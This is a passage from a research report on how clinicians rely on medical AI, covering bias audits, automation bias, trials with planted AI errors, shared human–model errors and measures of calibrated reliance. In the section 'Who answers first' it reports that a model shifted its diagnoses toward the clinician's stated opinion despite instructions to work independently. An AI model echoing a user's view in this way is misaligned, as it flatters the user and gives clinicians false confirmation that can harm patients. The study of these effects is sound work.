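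More recently, Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, showed 50 physicians a video of a patient with chest pain. Half saw a white man and half saw a Black woman. The physicians answered four questions, saw advice from GPT-4 and could then change their answers. Average scores rose from 47% to 65% among physicians who saw the man and from 63% to 80% among those who saw the woman, so the advice helped both groups about equally.

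The study is reassuring about one kind of tool, but it did not test whether physicians would notice or resist advice that was worse for one patient, because nobody gave them such advice. Physicians in both groups saw the same prepared advice for the first two questions and put their own questions to the model for the other two. They readily changed their minds after reading the AI's answer, which is useful only when the answer is good.

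Clinicians can also give unequal care when the software advising them is fair. In *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones*, Groh, Badri and colleagues (2024) gave doctors a diagnostic tool that was fair across skin tones. The tool raised the accuracy of both specialists and generalists by more than 33%, but the gap in generalists' accuracy between light and dark skin grew. A hospital that audits only the software would miss this, so it also needs to compare clinicians' decisions across patient groups when they use the software.

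A newer study of skin disease, *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Duhaime and colleagues, 2025), had a better result. Its experiments involved 623 members of the public and 153 primary care physicians. MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* reports that a model designed to counter bias against darker skin improved accuracy and reduced the gap between skin tones. The model's designers probably deserve much of the credit, since the non-experts in the study improved largely by relying on the model.

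### What the UC Davis panel reviewed

Bennett and colleagues, including Courtney Lyles, report that the expert panel in UC Davis Health's public case for human review had nine members: a radiologist, an ophthalmologist, two social scientists, a specialist in how people use medical devices and four AI researchers.

The models they examined made predictions from chest X-rays and photographs of eyes. Another program generated altered versions of the images to show which visible features raised or lowered a prediction. The panel then worked through the features in four steps:

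1. The clinicians and AI researchers described each feature in plain language and looked for a medical explanation.
2. The social scientists and the device specialist looked for other explanations and questioned how the data had been collected.
3. The whole panel proposed reasons why the feature helped the model make its prediction.
4. The panel agreed on how well established the link was and whether it needed further investigation.

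One model's prediction of low hemoglobin, a sign of anemia, was linked to eyeliner. The clinicians first suggested that menstruation can cause anemia and that people who menstruate are more likely to wear eye makeup. The other panelists asked whether something else might explain both, and whether the link would hold in a dataset of only women or in one with a wider range of skin tones and eyeliner colors.

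Another model was more likely to label a chest X-ray abnormal if the image looked overexposed. Exposure can depend on which way the patient faces the X-ray machine, which can depend on whether the patient is well enough to stand. The model might therefore have been responding to how staff took the image as well as to what was in the lungs. UC Davis Health calls such patterns "shortcut features".

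A radiologist who signs a report on one X-ray is unlikely to discover this. She sees the image and the model's answer, which may well be correct for that patient. The panel saw which features influenced the model's answers across many images, and its members had different reasons for doubting those features. It could also recommend retraining the model on other data, whereas the radiologist can only accept or reject the answer for her patient.

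This is a good argument for reviewing models before hospitals rely on them, but the study did not measure how well such review works. The panel produced hypotheses that still needed testing, and nobody compared a model's bias before and after the panel's advice. Google funded the work, and most of the panelists worked there. Bennett and colleagues recommend including patient advocates, though this panel had none. They say they should have specifically recruited Black panelists with experience of racism, and they acknowledge that many developers will struggle to assemble such a group.

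UC Davis Health can therefore cite the study to support expert panels, but the study gives patients no reason to believe that a doctor's signature on a note or scan protects them from bias.

### How many hospitals test for bias

Most US hospitals that use predictive AI say they test at least some of it for bias. Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, analyzed answers from 1,587 such hospitals in 2024.

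| What hospitals check | For at least some models | For all or most models |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 82% | 71% |
| Bias | 74% | 57% |
| Performance after launch | 79% | 58% |

The share of hospitals testing all or most of their models for bias rose from 44% in 2023 to 57% in 2024. But 21% of hospitals answered "don't know" when asked about bias testing. The survey normally went to the person who knew most about the hospital's information technology, so doctors treating patients in those hospitals are unlikely to know either.

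The hospitals reported these figures themselves, and the figures do not show what each hospital counted as a test. One hospital may have compared missed cases across ten groups of patients, while another may have read the vendor's summary. Only about half of the invited hospitals responded, although the researchers weighted the results to allow for that. The questions were about predictive models, so the answers do not cover tests of ambient scribes or draft replies.

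Health care organizations still seem to define "validation" of AI tools differently. TechTarget's *AI testing, validation common but inconsistent across healthcare providers* describes a report based on interviews with 27 US health care leaders in May and June 2026. Of the organizations that had deployed tools from outside companies, 92% said they evaluated them. For some, validation meant checking that a tool fitted into the working day, while others also looked at accuracy, bias and changes in performance over time. Only 44% of the leaders had a dedicated place to test tools.

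Chang and colleagues found that small, rural and independent hospitals were less likely to test for bias. These hospitals may also see too few patients from some groups to detect a gap alone, in which case they would need to pool results with other hospitals or get them from the vendor. Runquist (2026), in *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias*, argues that the leaders who buy and monitor AI have the most direct power over whether it widens disparities. He offers them a checklist to use before buying a tool, model contract clauses for vendors and a scaled-down approach for small hospitals. He also warns that hospitals are adopting AI faster than they are building ways to detect unfair results, while the federal government is narrowing its requirements.

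## Automation bias: why trained reviewers accept wrong output

Testing can show a hospital how often a model is wrong, but not how often clinicians will accept its mistakes. In the experiment on mental health emergencies, people made fair decisions on their own but less fair ones when biased software gave them instructions. Even experienced doctors who know that AI makes mistakes can follow a wrong diagnosis or dose in the same way.

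### One wrong reading, five explanations

Automation bias, or accepting automated output too readily, is much older than ChatGPT. *Black Box Warning*, a 2023 paper on language models in infectious disease, traces the idea to aviation, where autopilots failed to eliminate crashes partly because people became complacent and followed imperfect guidance. It also cites a study of software that reads electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity. When the software wrongly reported atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, clinicians accepted the reading in a quarter of cases, and patients received unnecessary drugs in 10% of cases.

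Suppose five doctors each accept the same false report of atrial fibrillation. Some of them may have reasons other than automation bias for accepting it.

| Why the doctor accepts it | Name |
|---|---|
| The software said so, and she didn't look properly at the tracing | Automation bias |
| Her attention has slipped after hundreds of correct readings | Vigilance decrement |
| She already suspected atrial fibrillation, so she looked less hard at a reading that agreed with her | Confirmation bias |
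| She looked carefully, but years of relying on software have left her worse at reading tracings | Loss of skill |
| The software is right more often than she is, and checking would delay urgent treatment | Reasonable reliance |

The patient gets the wrong diagnosis in every case, but the remedies differ. A break might help the doctor whose attention has slipped, while the one who has lost her skill needs practice. The doctor who reasonably relied on the software may need no remedy. If she is right about its accuracy, requiring her to check every reading could harm more patients through delay than it protects.

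AHRQ, the federal agency that called the clinician "the final filter", warns about every item in the table except reasonable reliance. It notes that automation bias is particularly likely under time pressure or a heavy workload.

Researchers can best isolate automation bias by recording what clinicians think before they see the software's answer. *Beyond Time Saved*, a 2026 paper on evaluating AI documentation, cites a study of prescribing software in which wrong advice led clinicians to abandon a correct first judgment in about 5% of cases. Those patients would have been better off if the software had given no advice. The paper also warns that such results may not transfer directly to AI-written notes, where the clinician reviews a whole narrative and the error may be an omission.

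### Why a good tool's mistakes are hard to catch

A doctor who disagrees with an AI has to decide which of them is more likely to be wrong. Suppose she is right 90% of the time on a certain kind of question, her errors are unrelated to the AI's, and one of the two is right.

| How often the AI is right | Chance that the doctor is right when they disagree |
|---|---|
| 80% | 69% |
| 90% | 50% |
| 95% | 32% |
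| 99% | 8% |

A doctor who disagrees with the least accurate tool should usually trust herself. If she disagrees with the most accurate one, she would be right to defer to it about 11 times out of 12, but always deferring would mean accepting every mistake she had correctly spotted. So a more accurate tool's remaining errors can be harder to catch, even when the doctor is thinking clearly. The best she can do is look again when they disagree, especially if a mistake would be dangerous.

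Few doctors make this calculation, but they do learn from experience how far to trust a tool. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment that exploited this. Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with help from what the radiologists believed was a new AI product. The researchers had made up its suggestions, with the first ten all correct to establish trust and 12 of the next 40 wrong.

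| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped considerably, but even the most experienced radiologists got fewer than half of the mammograms right when the suggestion was wrong. Ten good suggestions are far fewer than a doctor would see from a real tool over several months.

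According to AHRQ, people are especially poor at monitoring highly reliable systems. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review of AI in medical education, reports that users also defer more when an answer is harder to verify. A good tool's errors may well be concentrated in difficult cases, which take longest to verify.

Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter (2024), in *The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark*, argue that clinicians' watchfulness is an unreliable safeguard and that better design should support it. Telling doctors to be careful does little about the reasons they stop checking.

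### A trial of physicians trained to question AI

Many hospitals would probably try training first. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the answers critically.

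The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult their usual references and recommendations from ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-4o. Half were offered the recommendations as the model wrote them. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes the errors as clinically significant and reports that about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT.

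According to the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), physicians earned points for naming three plausible diagnoses, listing the findings for and against each, choosing the most likely diagnosis and proposing next steps. The physicians who graded the answers did not know which group each participant was in.

| Average per case | Advice without planted errors | Errors planted in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
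|---|---|---|---|
| Overall reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points |
| Accuracy of top diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points |

These averages cover all six cases, including three with no planted error. If the physicians in both groups did equally well on those three, the loss on the other three was about twice the average loss, or about 28 points on the reasoning score. Scores also varied more in the group with planted errors, as expected if some answers went badly wrong and others were unaffected.

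Wrong advice still affected physicians who had taken the course, but the trial can't show whether the course helped. Everyone took it, so there was no untrained group for comparison, and untrained physicians might have done even worse.

The trial also had no group without AI. Physicians who received a flawed recommendation went without a good one, so part of the 14 points, possibly a large part, may reflect missing help rather than harm from the error. In a companion trial, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, trained physicians scored 71.4% with a language model and 42.6% with conventional resources alone. The two trials may have used different cases, so the scores aren't directly comparable. Even so, a physician whose AI is wrong in half of all cases might do better on average than one with no AI.

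*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which incorrect AI recommendations made diagnoses significantly less accurate than they were without AI.

The trial had fewer than the 50 physicians planned, but the effect was large enough that the shortfall matters little. The written cases are a bigger limitation, because a doctor with a real patient can ask another question or repeat an examination. As in the MedStar simulation, the planted errors were also unrealistically common, which may have put some physicians on their guard. The trial is good evidence that 20 hours of training is not enough, but its 14-point effect is not an estimate of the effect in a clinic. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026), a later study by some of the same researchers,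 tests whether cues about the AI's accuracy help.

### A diagnostic copilot in simulated consultations

A Spanish simulation included the comparison that the Lahore trial lacked. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, had 13 family doctors hold 260 spoken consultations with AI-simulated patients, using deliberately difficult cases. In 140 consultations, selected at random, a diagnostic "copilot" listened and displayed possible diagnoses and questions to ask. In the other 120, it ran in the background without showing the doctor anything.

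Because the copilot always produced a suggestion, the researchers could count how often doctors reached its wrong answer without having seen it.

| Result | Copilot visible | Copilot hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis among the doctor's top three | 105 of 140 (75%) | 78 of 120 (65%) |
| Doctor's first diagnosis matched the copilot's wrong suggestion | 29 of 51 (57%) | 19 of 47 (40%) |
| Doctor's first diagnosis matched the copilot's right suggestion | 73 of 89 (82%) | 47 of 73 (64%) |

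The totals of 89 and 73 in the last row assume the copilot was right whenever the researchers did not class it as wrong. On that assumption, seeing the copilot made doctors about 17 percentage points more likely to give its answer, whether that answer was right or wrong. The doctors did better overall because the copilot was right more often than wrong.

When the copilot was wrong, doctors who saw its suggestion made the same mistake 57% of the time, and doctors whose suggestions were hidden made it 40% of the time. Deference to the copilot therefore doesn't explain all of the 57%. The remaining difference may be due to automation bias or chance. After adjustment, the plausible range ran from about 3 points fewer matching errors with the copilot to 37 points more.

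The benefit seemed to depend on difficulty. The copilot raised accuracy by about 44 percentage points in the hardest quarter of cases, but accuracy was about 8 points lower with it in the easiest quarter. That makes sense, since a suggestion can't help a doctor who would have solved the case alone, but it can mislead them. However, the researchers ranked the cases by how well doctors did without the copilot, which by itself tends to exaggerate such a pattern.

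The doctors could not use reference works or search engines in either condition, so the gain over ordinary practice would probably be smaller. The affiliations listed on the paper include Medsys AI, which makes the copilot.

### Clinicians who did better with AI

The best recent evidence in favor of AI assistance comes from a test with no planted errors. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) built 100 cases from questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford. At least three physicians, most of them specialists, rated the benefit and harm of each action a doctor might take. A plan lost points for recommending something harmful or leaving out something important, and lost more if the possible harm was severe.

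The researchers then asked 101 US generalist physicians to write plans for six cases each: two without AI, two with access to GPT-5.4 and two with any resource they liked. Plans scored higher in both conditions that allowed AI. The gap was wider between physicians who actually used AI and those who did not, though physicians who choose to use it may differ in other ways.

The physicians' main problem with the AI was that they often left its good recommendations out of their plans, the reverse of automation bias. Even with AI assistance, they scored lower than leading models working alone. If they had included everything GPT-5.4 suggested to them, their plans would have scored higher than both the ones they wrote and the AI's own. Blanket distrust would make them leave out more good advice.

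Some of the models' advantage may come from writing more thorough plans. The automated grader was strict, and a doctor who assumed a follow-up visit but didn't write it down could lose points. The models also made errors that could cause severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the model, and most of these errors were omissions. Doing nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases, so a patient without quick access to a specialist might reasonably accept some risk from AI.

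How clinicians use a model may matter as much as whether they have one. In a 2024 trial, Goh, Gallo and colleagues found that access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' scores (*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*). Everett, Bunning and colleagues used the same cases and scoring with 70 clinicians, but instructed the model to compare its reasoning with the clinician's and point out disagreements (*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*). Clinicians scored 85% when they saw the AI's analysis first and 82% when they answered first, compared with 75% without AI. These clinicians also had more experience with AI than those in the earlier trial, which may explain part of the improvement.

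Everett and colleagues also examined individual cases in which clinicians answered before consulting the AI. After clinicians consulted it, their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases, fell in 12 and stayed the same in the rest. A hospital that looked only at the average improvement would miss the 12 cases, about 8% of the total, in which a clinician did worse.

### How errors can fall overall and still reach new patients

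*Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) uses a worked example to help explain how AI can reduce errors overall while causing new ones. A hypothetical hospital gives the same 1,000 cases separately to its clinicians and to a model, then compares both sets of answers with the correct ones.

| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Clinician right** | 845 | 60 |
| **Clinician wrong** | 80 | 15 |

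Working alone, the clinicians make 95 errors. If they saw the model's answers, they might switch to the right answer in half of the 80 cases where only they were wrong, which would remove 40 errors. They might also follow the model in a third of the 60 cases where only the model was wrong, which would add 20. The total would then fall from 95 to 75.

A trial would correctly report an improvement of about a fifth. But 20 patients would suffer an error they would have avoided without the AI, and they are different people from the 40 who benefited. This is why a study like NOHARM, which measures average performance, can find a benefit while a study with planted errors finds harm, and both findings can be correct for the same tool.

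Getting better at resisting wrong advice would help even when the average is already good. If clinicians in this example never followed the model's mistakes, they would make 55 errors instead of 75.

### Two readers with the same blind spot

Suppose a model makes 75 errors, and clinicians working alone would get 60 of those cases right. Even careful reviewers might then catch only about 80% of the model's errors. The other 15 cases, which clinicians would also get wrong, are the hardest to fix. If the clinician and the model make the same mistake, their agreement looks like confirmation. Closer attention might not help much, since the clinician would have reached a wrong answer anyway.

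If the clinician's errors and the model's were unrelated, both would be wrong in 9.5% × 7.5% of cases, or about seven in 1,000. The example has 15, about twice as many. Amoei and colleagues suggest two reasons to expect such overlap: some cases are hard for everyone, and models trained on text written by people may pick up the habits of thought that mislead clinicians. They cite a study in which lesions that radiologists found difficult on mammograms were also difficult for AI. Similarly, doctors who never saw the Spanish copilot's wrong diagnosis still often made the same one.

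A second reader adds safety only on cases that it gets right and the first reader gets wrong. Two models can both be 90% accurate, with one failing on cases the hospital's doctors also get wrong and the other on cases those doctors find easy. The second model would be much more useful to them. The same applies to AI that checks other AI. Wu and colleagues found that teams of models from different companies did better than teams in which one company's model reviewed its own output.

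Amoei and colleagues want every hospital to measure this overlap on its own cases before adopting a tool. Clinicians would record their answers without seeing the model's, and the hospital would sort the results as in the table above. It would repeat the check after any major update, because a model can become more accurate on average while its remaining errors shift to cases that clinicians also tend to get wrong. When a clinician and the model disagree, a second clinician would decide independently.

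The proposal is sensible but demanding. The paper suggests, for example, rejecting a tool if shared errors exceed 1.2 times the number expected by chance. It calculates that even a clinician and a model with unrelated errors would pass in only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases, and in 60% of audits with 20,000. Few hospitals could establish the right answer in so many cases. The threshold could also exclude useful tools. The model in the example would fail, although it was right in 80 of the 95 cases that clinicians got wrong. A hospital might do better to consider the number and seriousness of the shared errors than that ratio alone. To the authors' knowledge, nobody has published such an audit from a hospital's own cases.

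### Who answers first

Two readers who make different mistakes when working separately may make the same ones once they see each other's answers. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that both laypeople and physicians deferred more to an AI when they saw its answer before forming their own.

An AI model's output can also shift toward the clinician's opinion. Everett and colleagues checked 58 of their cases for whether the AI's list of diagnoses included all three of the clinician's. It did in 3% of cases when the AI answered first and in 48% when it was given the clinician's answer first, even though the researchers had told it to work independently. If a doctor types "I think this is pneumonia, do you agree?", the model's answer may just repeat her own opinion.

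Amoei and colleagues therefore recommend that clinicians record their own judgment before they see the model's. Everett and colleagues' results complicate that advice, because clinicians who saw the AI's analysis first did at least as well overall and scored about 9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. This is to be expected when the AI is usually right, since deferring to it will then usually lead to the right answer. Asking clinicians to go first may lose some of that benefit but give better protection when the AI is wrong. This tradeoff is most worthwhile where a mistake could be catastrophic.

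With ambient scribes and draft replies, the AI nearly always writes the first version. A doctor who wrote her own reply before opening the draft would not need the draft.

### Do clinicians lose skill?

Gitau warned that a pathologist who leaves routine cells to software may get worse at spotting its mistakes. *Artificial Intelligence-Induced Deskilling in Interventional Pulmonology*, a 2026 survey paper on lung procedures, calls this deskilling, meaning that a clinician's existing skills decline because automation has reduced independent practice.

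*Augmentation or erosion?* found only one study that directly showed such a loss of skill. The study looked at colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and AI can mark possible growths on the screen. Before the doctors began using AI for some procedures, they found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of colonoscopies. Afterwards, the rate was 22.4% in the colonoscopies they did without AI. UCSF CODEX's *AI exposure and clinicians deskilling in colonoscopy* featured the study in 2025. It was observational, meaning the researchers did not assign doctors to use AI or avoid it, so differences between the patients or a heavier workload might explain some of the fall.

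AI can also help people learn. In *Artificial intelligence-based expert trajectory guidance*, a 2026 study, surgical trainees practiced robot-assisted stitching of kidney wounds while AI showed them the path an expert's instruments would take. They still did better than the other trainees in sessions without the guidance. Unlike the colonoscopy doctors, who already had the skill and could leave some of the looking to the software, these trainees were learning a new skill and still had to make every stitch themselves.

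AHRQ points out that people remember information better when they produce it themselves than when they only read it. A doctor who uses an ambient scribe may therefore remember less about the patient than if she had written the note herself, which would make it harder for her to check the scribe's draft.

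## Calibrated skepticism: how it is defined, measured and improved

Calibrated skepticism means doubting an AI's output more when it is more likely to be wrong, and when an error would do more harm. It is an attempt to avoid both automation bias and the opposite problem of distrusting everything an AI produces. A doctor who distrusted every output would protect her patients from the AI's mistakes, but they would lose its help whenever it was right.

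### From trust in a machine to doubt about one output

Researchers who study how people work with machines have long held that trust in a system should match what the system can do. *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (2026) traces the idea to papers by Parasuraman and Riley (1997) and Lee and See (2004). People who trust a system too much become complacent and stop checking it, while those with blanket distrust reject or ignore its output whether or not it is right.

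Suppose an AI drafts two replies for a doctor, one confirming an appointment and one telling a patient how to reduce a steroid dose. A complacent doctor glances at both and sends them, and a doctor with blanket distrust deletes both and starts again. A doctor with calibrated skepticism glances at the first and checks the second against the patient's prescription.

Calibrated skepticism requires more than knowing a tool's average accuracy. If a tool is right 90% of the time and a doctor believes that, her trust matches its record, but she still doesn't know which answers to reject. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance on AI, defines appropriate reliance more strictly, as telling correct advice from incorrect advice and acting accordingly.

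Clinicians can trust wrong AI recommendations less than correct ones and still accept many of them. Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026), in *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, gave 59 nurses and nine physicians 21 short cases each, with an AI recommendation for every case. Eleven of the recommendations were wrong. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants' trust scores were about 0.8 points lower for wrong recommendations than for correct ones, before anyone told them which were wrong. Yet they accepted half of the wrong recommendations (374 of 748). They also rejected 13% to 16% of the correct ones, depending on how the researchers counted cases in which time ran out.

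They still made the right choice more often (about 66% of the time) than if they had rejected everything (52%) or accepted everything (48%).

### Why "always double-check" is poor advice

A clinician told to "always double-check" still doesn't know what to check first or how thoroughly. For example, a doctor might have 20 minutes to review 20 AI drafts. Sixteen are about appointments and paperwork, and 0.1% of such drafts contain a hazardous error. The other four are about symptoms or drugs, and 5% of such drafts contain one. In these clinical drafts, she catches 30% of the errors with a one-minute read and 90% with a four-minute check against the record. For simplicity, we assume she catches none of the errors in the paperwork.

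| How she spends the 20 minutes | Hazardous drafts that get through, per 1,000 drafts |
|---|---|
| One minute on every draft | About 8 |
| Four minutes on each clinical draft, 15 seconds on each of the others | About 2 |

The numbers are invented. The doctor follows the advice in both cases and takes equally long, but she does better in the second because she knows where a mistake is likely and dangerous.

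Sorting drafts this way is harder in practice. The Dartmouth patient with constant nausea, for example, might have seemed to be asking a routine question about side effects. A doctor also needs to know how a tool tends to fail. If it leaves things out more often than it makes things up, she should spend less time rereading its sentences and more time thinking about what is missing.

"Trust but verify" has the same gap. Choudhury and colleagues note that clinicians commonly take this approach to the work of residents and colleagues, but that an AI does not share responsibility and often can't clarify what it meant. A doctor can ask a resident how sure she is about a dose, and over several months learns which residents are careful and what each tends to get wrong. The doctor may never learn as much about an AI tool, especially if the vendor updates it every few weeks.

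### What blanket distrust costs

A German experiment suggests how much correct AI advice clinicians can fail to use. Küper and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, showed 223 dermatologists 24 images of skin lesions. For each image, the dermatologist moved a slider between "definitely benign" and "definitely malignant", saw where the AI had placed it and could then move it again. The researchers said at the start that the AI was 80% accurate, which was roughly true because they had set it to be wrong on five of the 24 images.

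The dermatologists were right in 64% of cases on their own and 65% after seeing the AI's ratings. If they had always copied the AI, they would have been right in 79%.

The dermatologists were wrong while the AI was right in 1,384 cases, and they kept their wrong answer in 1,245 of them. They followed the AI into a mistake only 82 times. They lost far more correct answers by distrusting the AI than by deferring to it, so looking only for automation bias would miss the larger problem.

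The scoring may make the dermatologists look more stubborn than they were. A rating near the middle of the slider counted as wrong, so a dermatologist who moved from "probably benign" to "not sure" about a cancer got no credit, although she might well have ordered a biopsy. But such moves can't explain much of the result, since on average the dermatologists moved only about a tenth of the way toward the AI's rating. They also had little reason to move further, because the AI gave a number without indicating which features of the image it was based on.

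*Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* reports that novices tend to rely on AI too much, while experts may rely on it too little. The German results didn't show this pattern, since dermatologists with up to five years' experience gained about as little from the AI as those with more.

*Calibrating Reliance* (Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini, 2026) pooled six simulations with over 300 medical professionals and also found that distrust was the more common problem. Participants diagnosed a case, saw the AI's diagnosis and then gave a final one. The cases included knee scans, spinal X-rays, heart tracings and endoscopy videos. When the AI disagreed with them, participants kept their own diagnosis 72% of the time, even though the simulated AI was about 80% accurate in most of the studies. The figure varied from 56% for spinal X-rays to 87% for knee scans, so describing clinicians in general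 as too trusting or too skeptical is probably a mistake.

Cabitza and colleagues also report that participants relied on the AI appropriately only 28% of the time. This figure makes their reliance look worse than it was. When a participant and the AI were both right from the start, the case counted as appropriate only if the participant became more confident, which a radiologist who was already certain could not do.

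### Two measures of calibration

Two percentages together give a better picture. Both need a record of what the person thought before seeing the AI's answer.

**adoption of correct advice = wrong answers changed to the AI's right answer ÷ all cases where the person was wrong and the AI was right**

**resistance to wrong advice = right answers kept ÷ all cases where the person was right and the AI was wrong**

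Researchers often call these relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance. A perfectly calibrated clinician would score 100% on both. A clinician can score 100% on the first by always copying the AI, or on the second by always ignoring it, but would then score 0% on the other. The German dermatologists adopted correct advice in 10% of cases and resisted wrong advice in 86%.

Some researchers instead measure how often people agree with the AI. This can't separate good reliance from bad, because people who agree may have followed the AI or reached the same answer independently. Choudhury and colleagues found that participants accepted half of the wrong recommendations, but that isn't a resistance score either. Participants didn't give their own diagnosis first, so some of them might have made the same mistakes without AI.

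Neither measure accounts for harm, so a dermatologist who abandons a correct diagnosis of melanoma counts the same as one who abandons a correct diagnosis of a wart. The measures also suit questions with one right answer better than notes and messages, for which the clinician usually hasn't written a first version to compare with the AI's. A hospital could measure something similar for draft replies by recording how many planted errors clinicians fix and how many good drafts they use. Discarding a good draft only adds a few minutes of typing, though, whereas a patient can lose months of treatment if a clinician discards a correct diagnosis.

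### A dermatology assistant that cites its sources

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, applied both measures to 46 physicians in dermatology from 21 countries. The researchers built CORA, a program that searches clinical guidelines and a textbook, answers a question with a language model and shows the passages it used. Each physician worked through 16 multiple-choice questions in three steps:

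1. The physician chose an answer alone.
2. The physician saw CORA's answer and the cited passages, and marked whether each passage supported that answer.
3. The physician kept or changed the first answer.

Average accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Thirty-seven physicians improved, eight stayed the same and one got worse. Some of the gain may have come from thinking about the question twice, since no group had a second look without CORA.

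The 736 answers fall into four groups. Some of the counts below follow from the published totals by subtraction.

| Physician's first answer | CORA's answer | Cases | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 473 | 467 |
| Wrong | Right | 171 | 110 |
| Right | Wrong | 48 | 31 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 44 | 0 |

The physicians adopted correct advice 110 of 171 times (64%, second row) and resisted wrong advice 31 of 48 times (65%, third row). They used CORA much better than the German dermatologists used their AI, though the tasks were too different for a direct comparison.

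They could still have done better. Copying CORA every time would have given 87.5% accuracy, and perfect scores on both measures would have given 94%.

### What one accuracy figure leaves out

The physicians had more than three times as many chances to adopt correct advice as to resist wrong advice, so adoption affected their overall accuracy much more. A hypothetical second group that gave up all 48 right answers in the third row could have reached the same 82.6% by adopting correct advice in 141 of 171 cases instead of 110. A hospital that looked only at accuracy could not tell the two groups apart, but the second group would not protect patients when CORA's wrong advice contradicted a physician's correct answer.

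The problem grows as tools improve. If CORA were wrong half as often, the third row would have fewer cases, and a group's resistance would affect its accuracy even less. Chanda and colleagues cite a review of 519 studies of language models in health care, over 95% of which used accuracy as their main measure. They recommend that researchers report separately on cases where the clinician and the AI disagree, particularly those where the AI is wrong.

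An overall resistance score can also mislead. The 65% in this study is an average of two very different figures, one for when the physician thought at least one cited passage supported CORA's answer and one for when the physician did not.

| | A passage seemed to support CORA | No passage seemed to |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted correct advice | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Resisted wrong advice | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

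Physicians gave up their own correct answer in 15 of 23 cases when a passage seemed to support a wrong one, but almost never when no passage did.

It was reasonable for them to take the citations seriously, because among the disagreements in the table, CORA was right in 121 of 144 cases (84%) when a passage seemed to support its answer and in 50 of 75 (67%) when none did. But a passage can be about the right disease and drug without containing the fact that settles the question. A physician who recognizes the topic may still feel she has verified the answer.

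The right-hand column also shows distrust. Physicians rejected 33 of 50 correct answers when they saw no support for them, and the lack of support may be why.

These figures are imprecise, especially the 35%, which could plausibly be anywhere from 17% to 53%. The researchers also didn't choose at random which wrong answers would seem supported. Those questions may have been harder, so physicians may have been less sure of their own answers to begin with. However, the experiment gave physicians more help and more reason to check the evidence than a clinic would. The software highlighted relevant sentences, and physicians had to judge every passage before they could continue. In a clinic, a busy doctor might see that an answer has a citation and never open it.

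### After a tool makes a mistake

Experience with a tool could help clinicians calibrate their doubt, but people don't always learn the right lesson from its errors. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* warns that clinical performance can suffer from algorithm aversion, a reluctance to use advice because it comes from software. Choudhury and colleagues cite research in which people reacted particularly strongly to a system's failures. In experiments by Rittenberg and colleagues, trust was hard to rebuild after a system performed badly, and sometimes fell even as the system became more reliable.

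In the study, participants learned after each case whether the AI had been right. Average trust scores in both groups began at about 5 out of 7. The AI's first four recommendations were correct, but the fifth was wrong, and the scores fell to about 3.5. One group finished at 3.2 and the other at 4.3. The groups saw different cases, so the errors alone may not explain the gap. Few participants gave up on the AI altogether, since 53 of the 68 accepted a correct recommendation on the 17th case.

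This AI was wrong more than half the time, so losing trust in it was sensible. Giving up on a good tool after one mistake would be a poor rule, though. Even a tool that is right 99% of the time has a 63% chance of making at least one mistake in 100 outputs, so a doctor who followed that rule would soon abandon almost any tool. She would do better to ask what kind of error it was. If an AI scribe confuses two drugs with similar names, she has good reason to check drug names more closely, but little reason to doubt its account of a sore knee.

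### Warnings and training

People may follow AI advice too often or too rarely overall, or they may follow it at about the right rate but on the wrong occasions. A general warning can only help with the first problem, because it is the same for every output.

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, compared a general warning with two other approaches. They asked 400 members of the public to answer logic questions from a law school admission test and to estimate the number of beans in a jar. Participants answered alone, saw advice from GPT-4o that might be right or wrong, and answered again. Some saw the plain advice, while the others saw one of three versions:

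- advice with a warning to verify it;
- advice in which highlighting marked the words the model was least certain of;
- guidance that left the participant to work out the answer.

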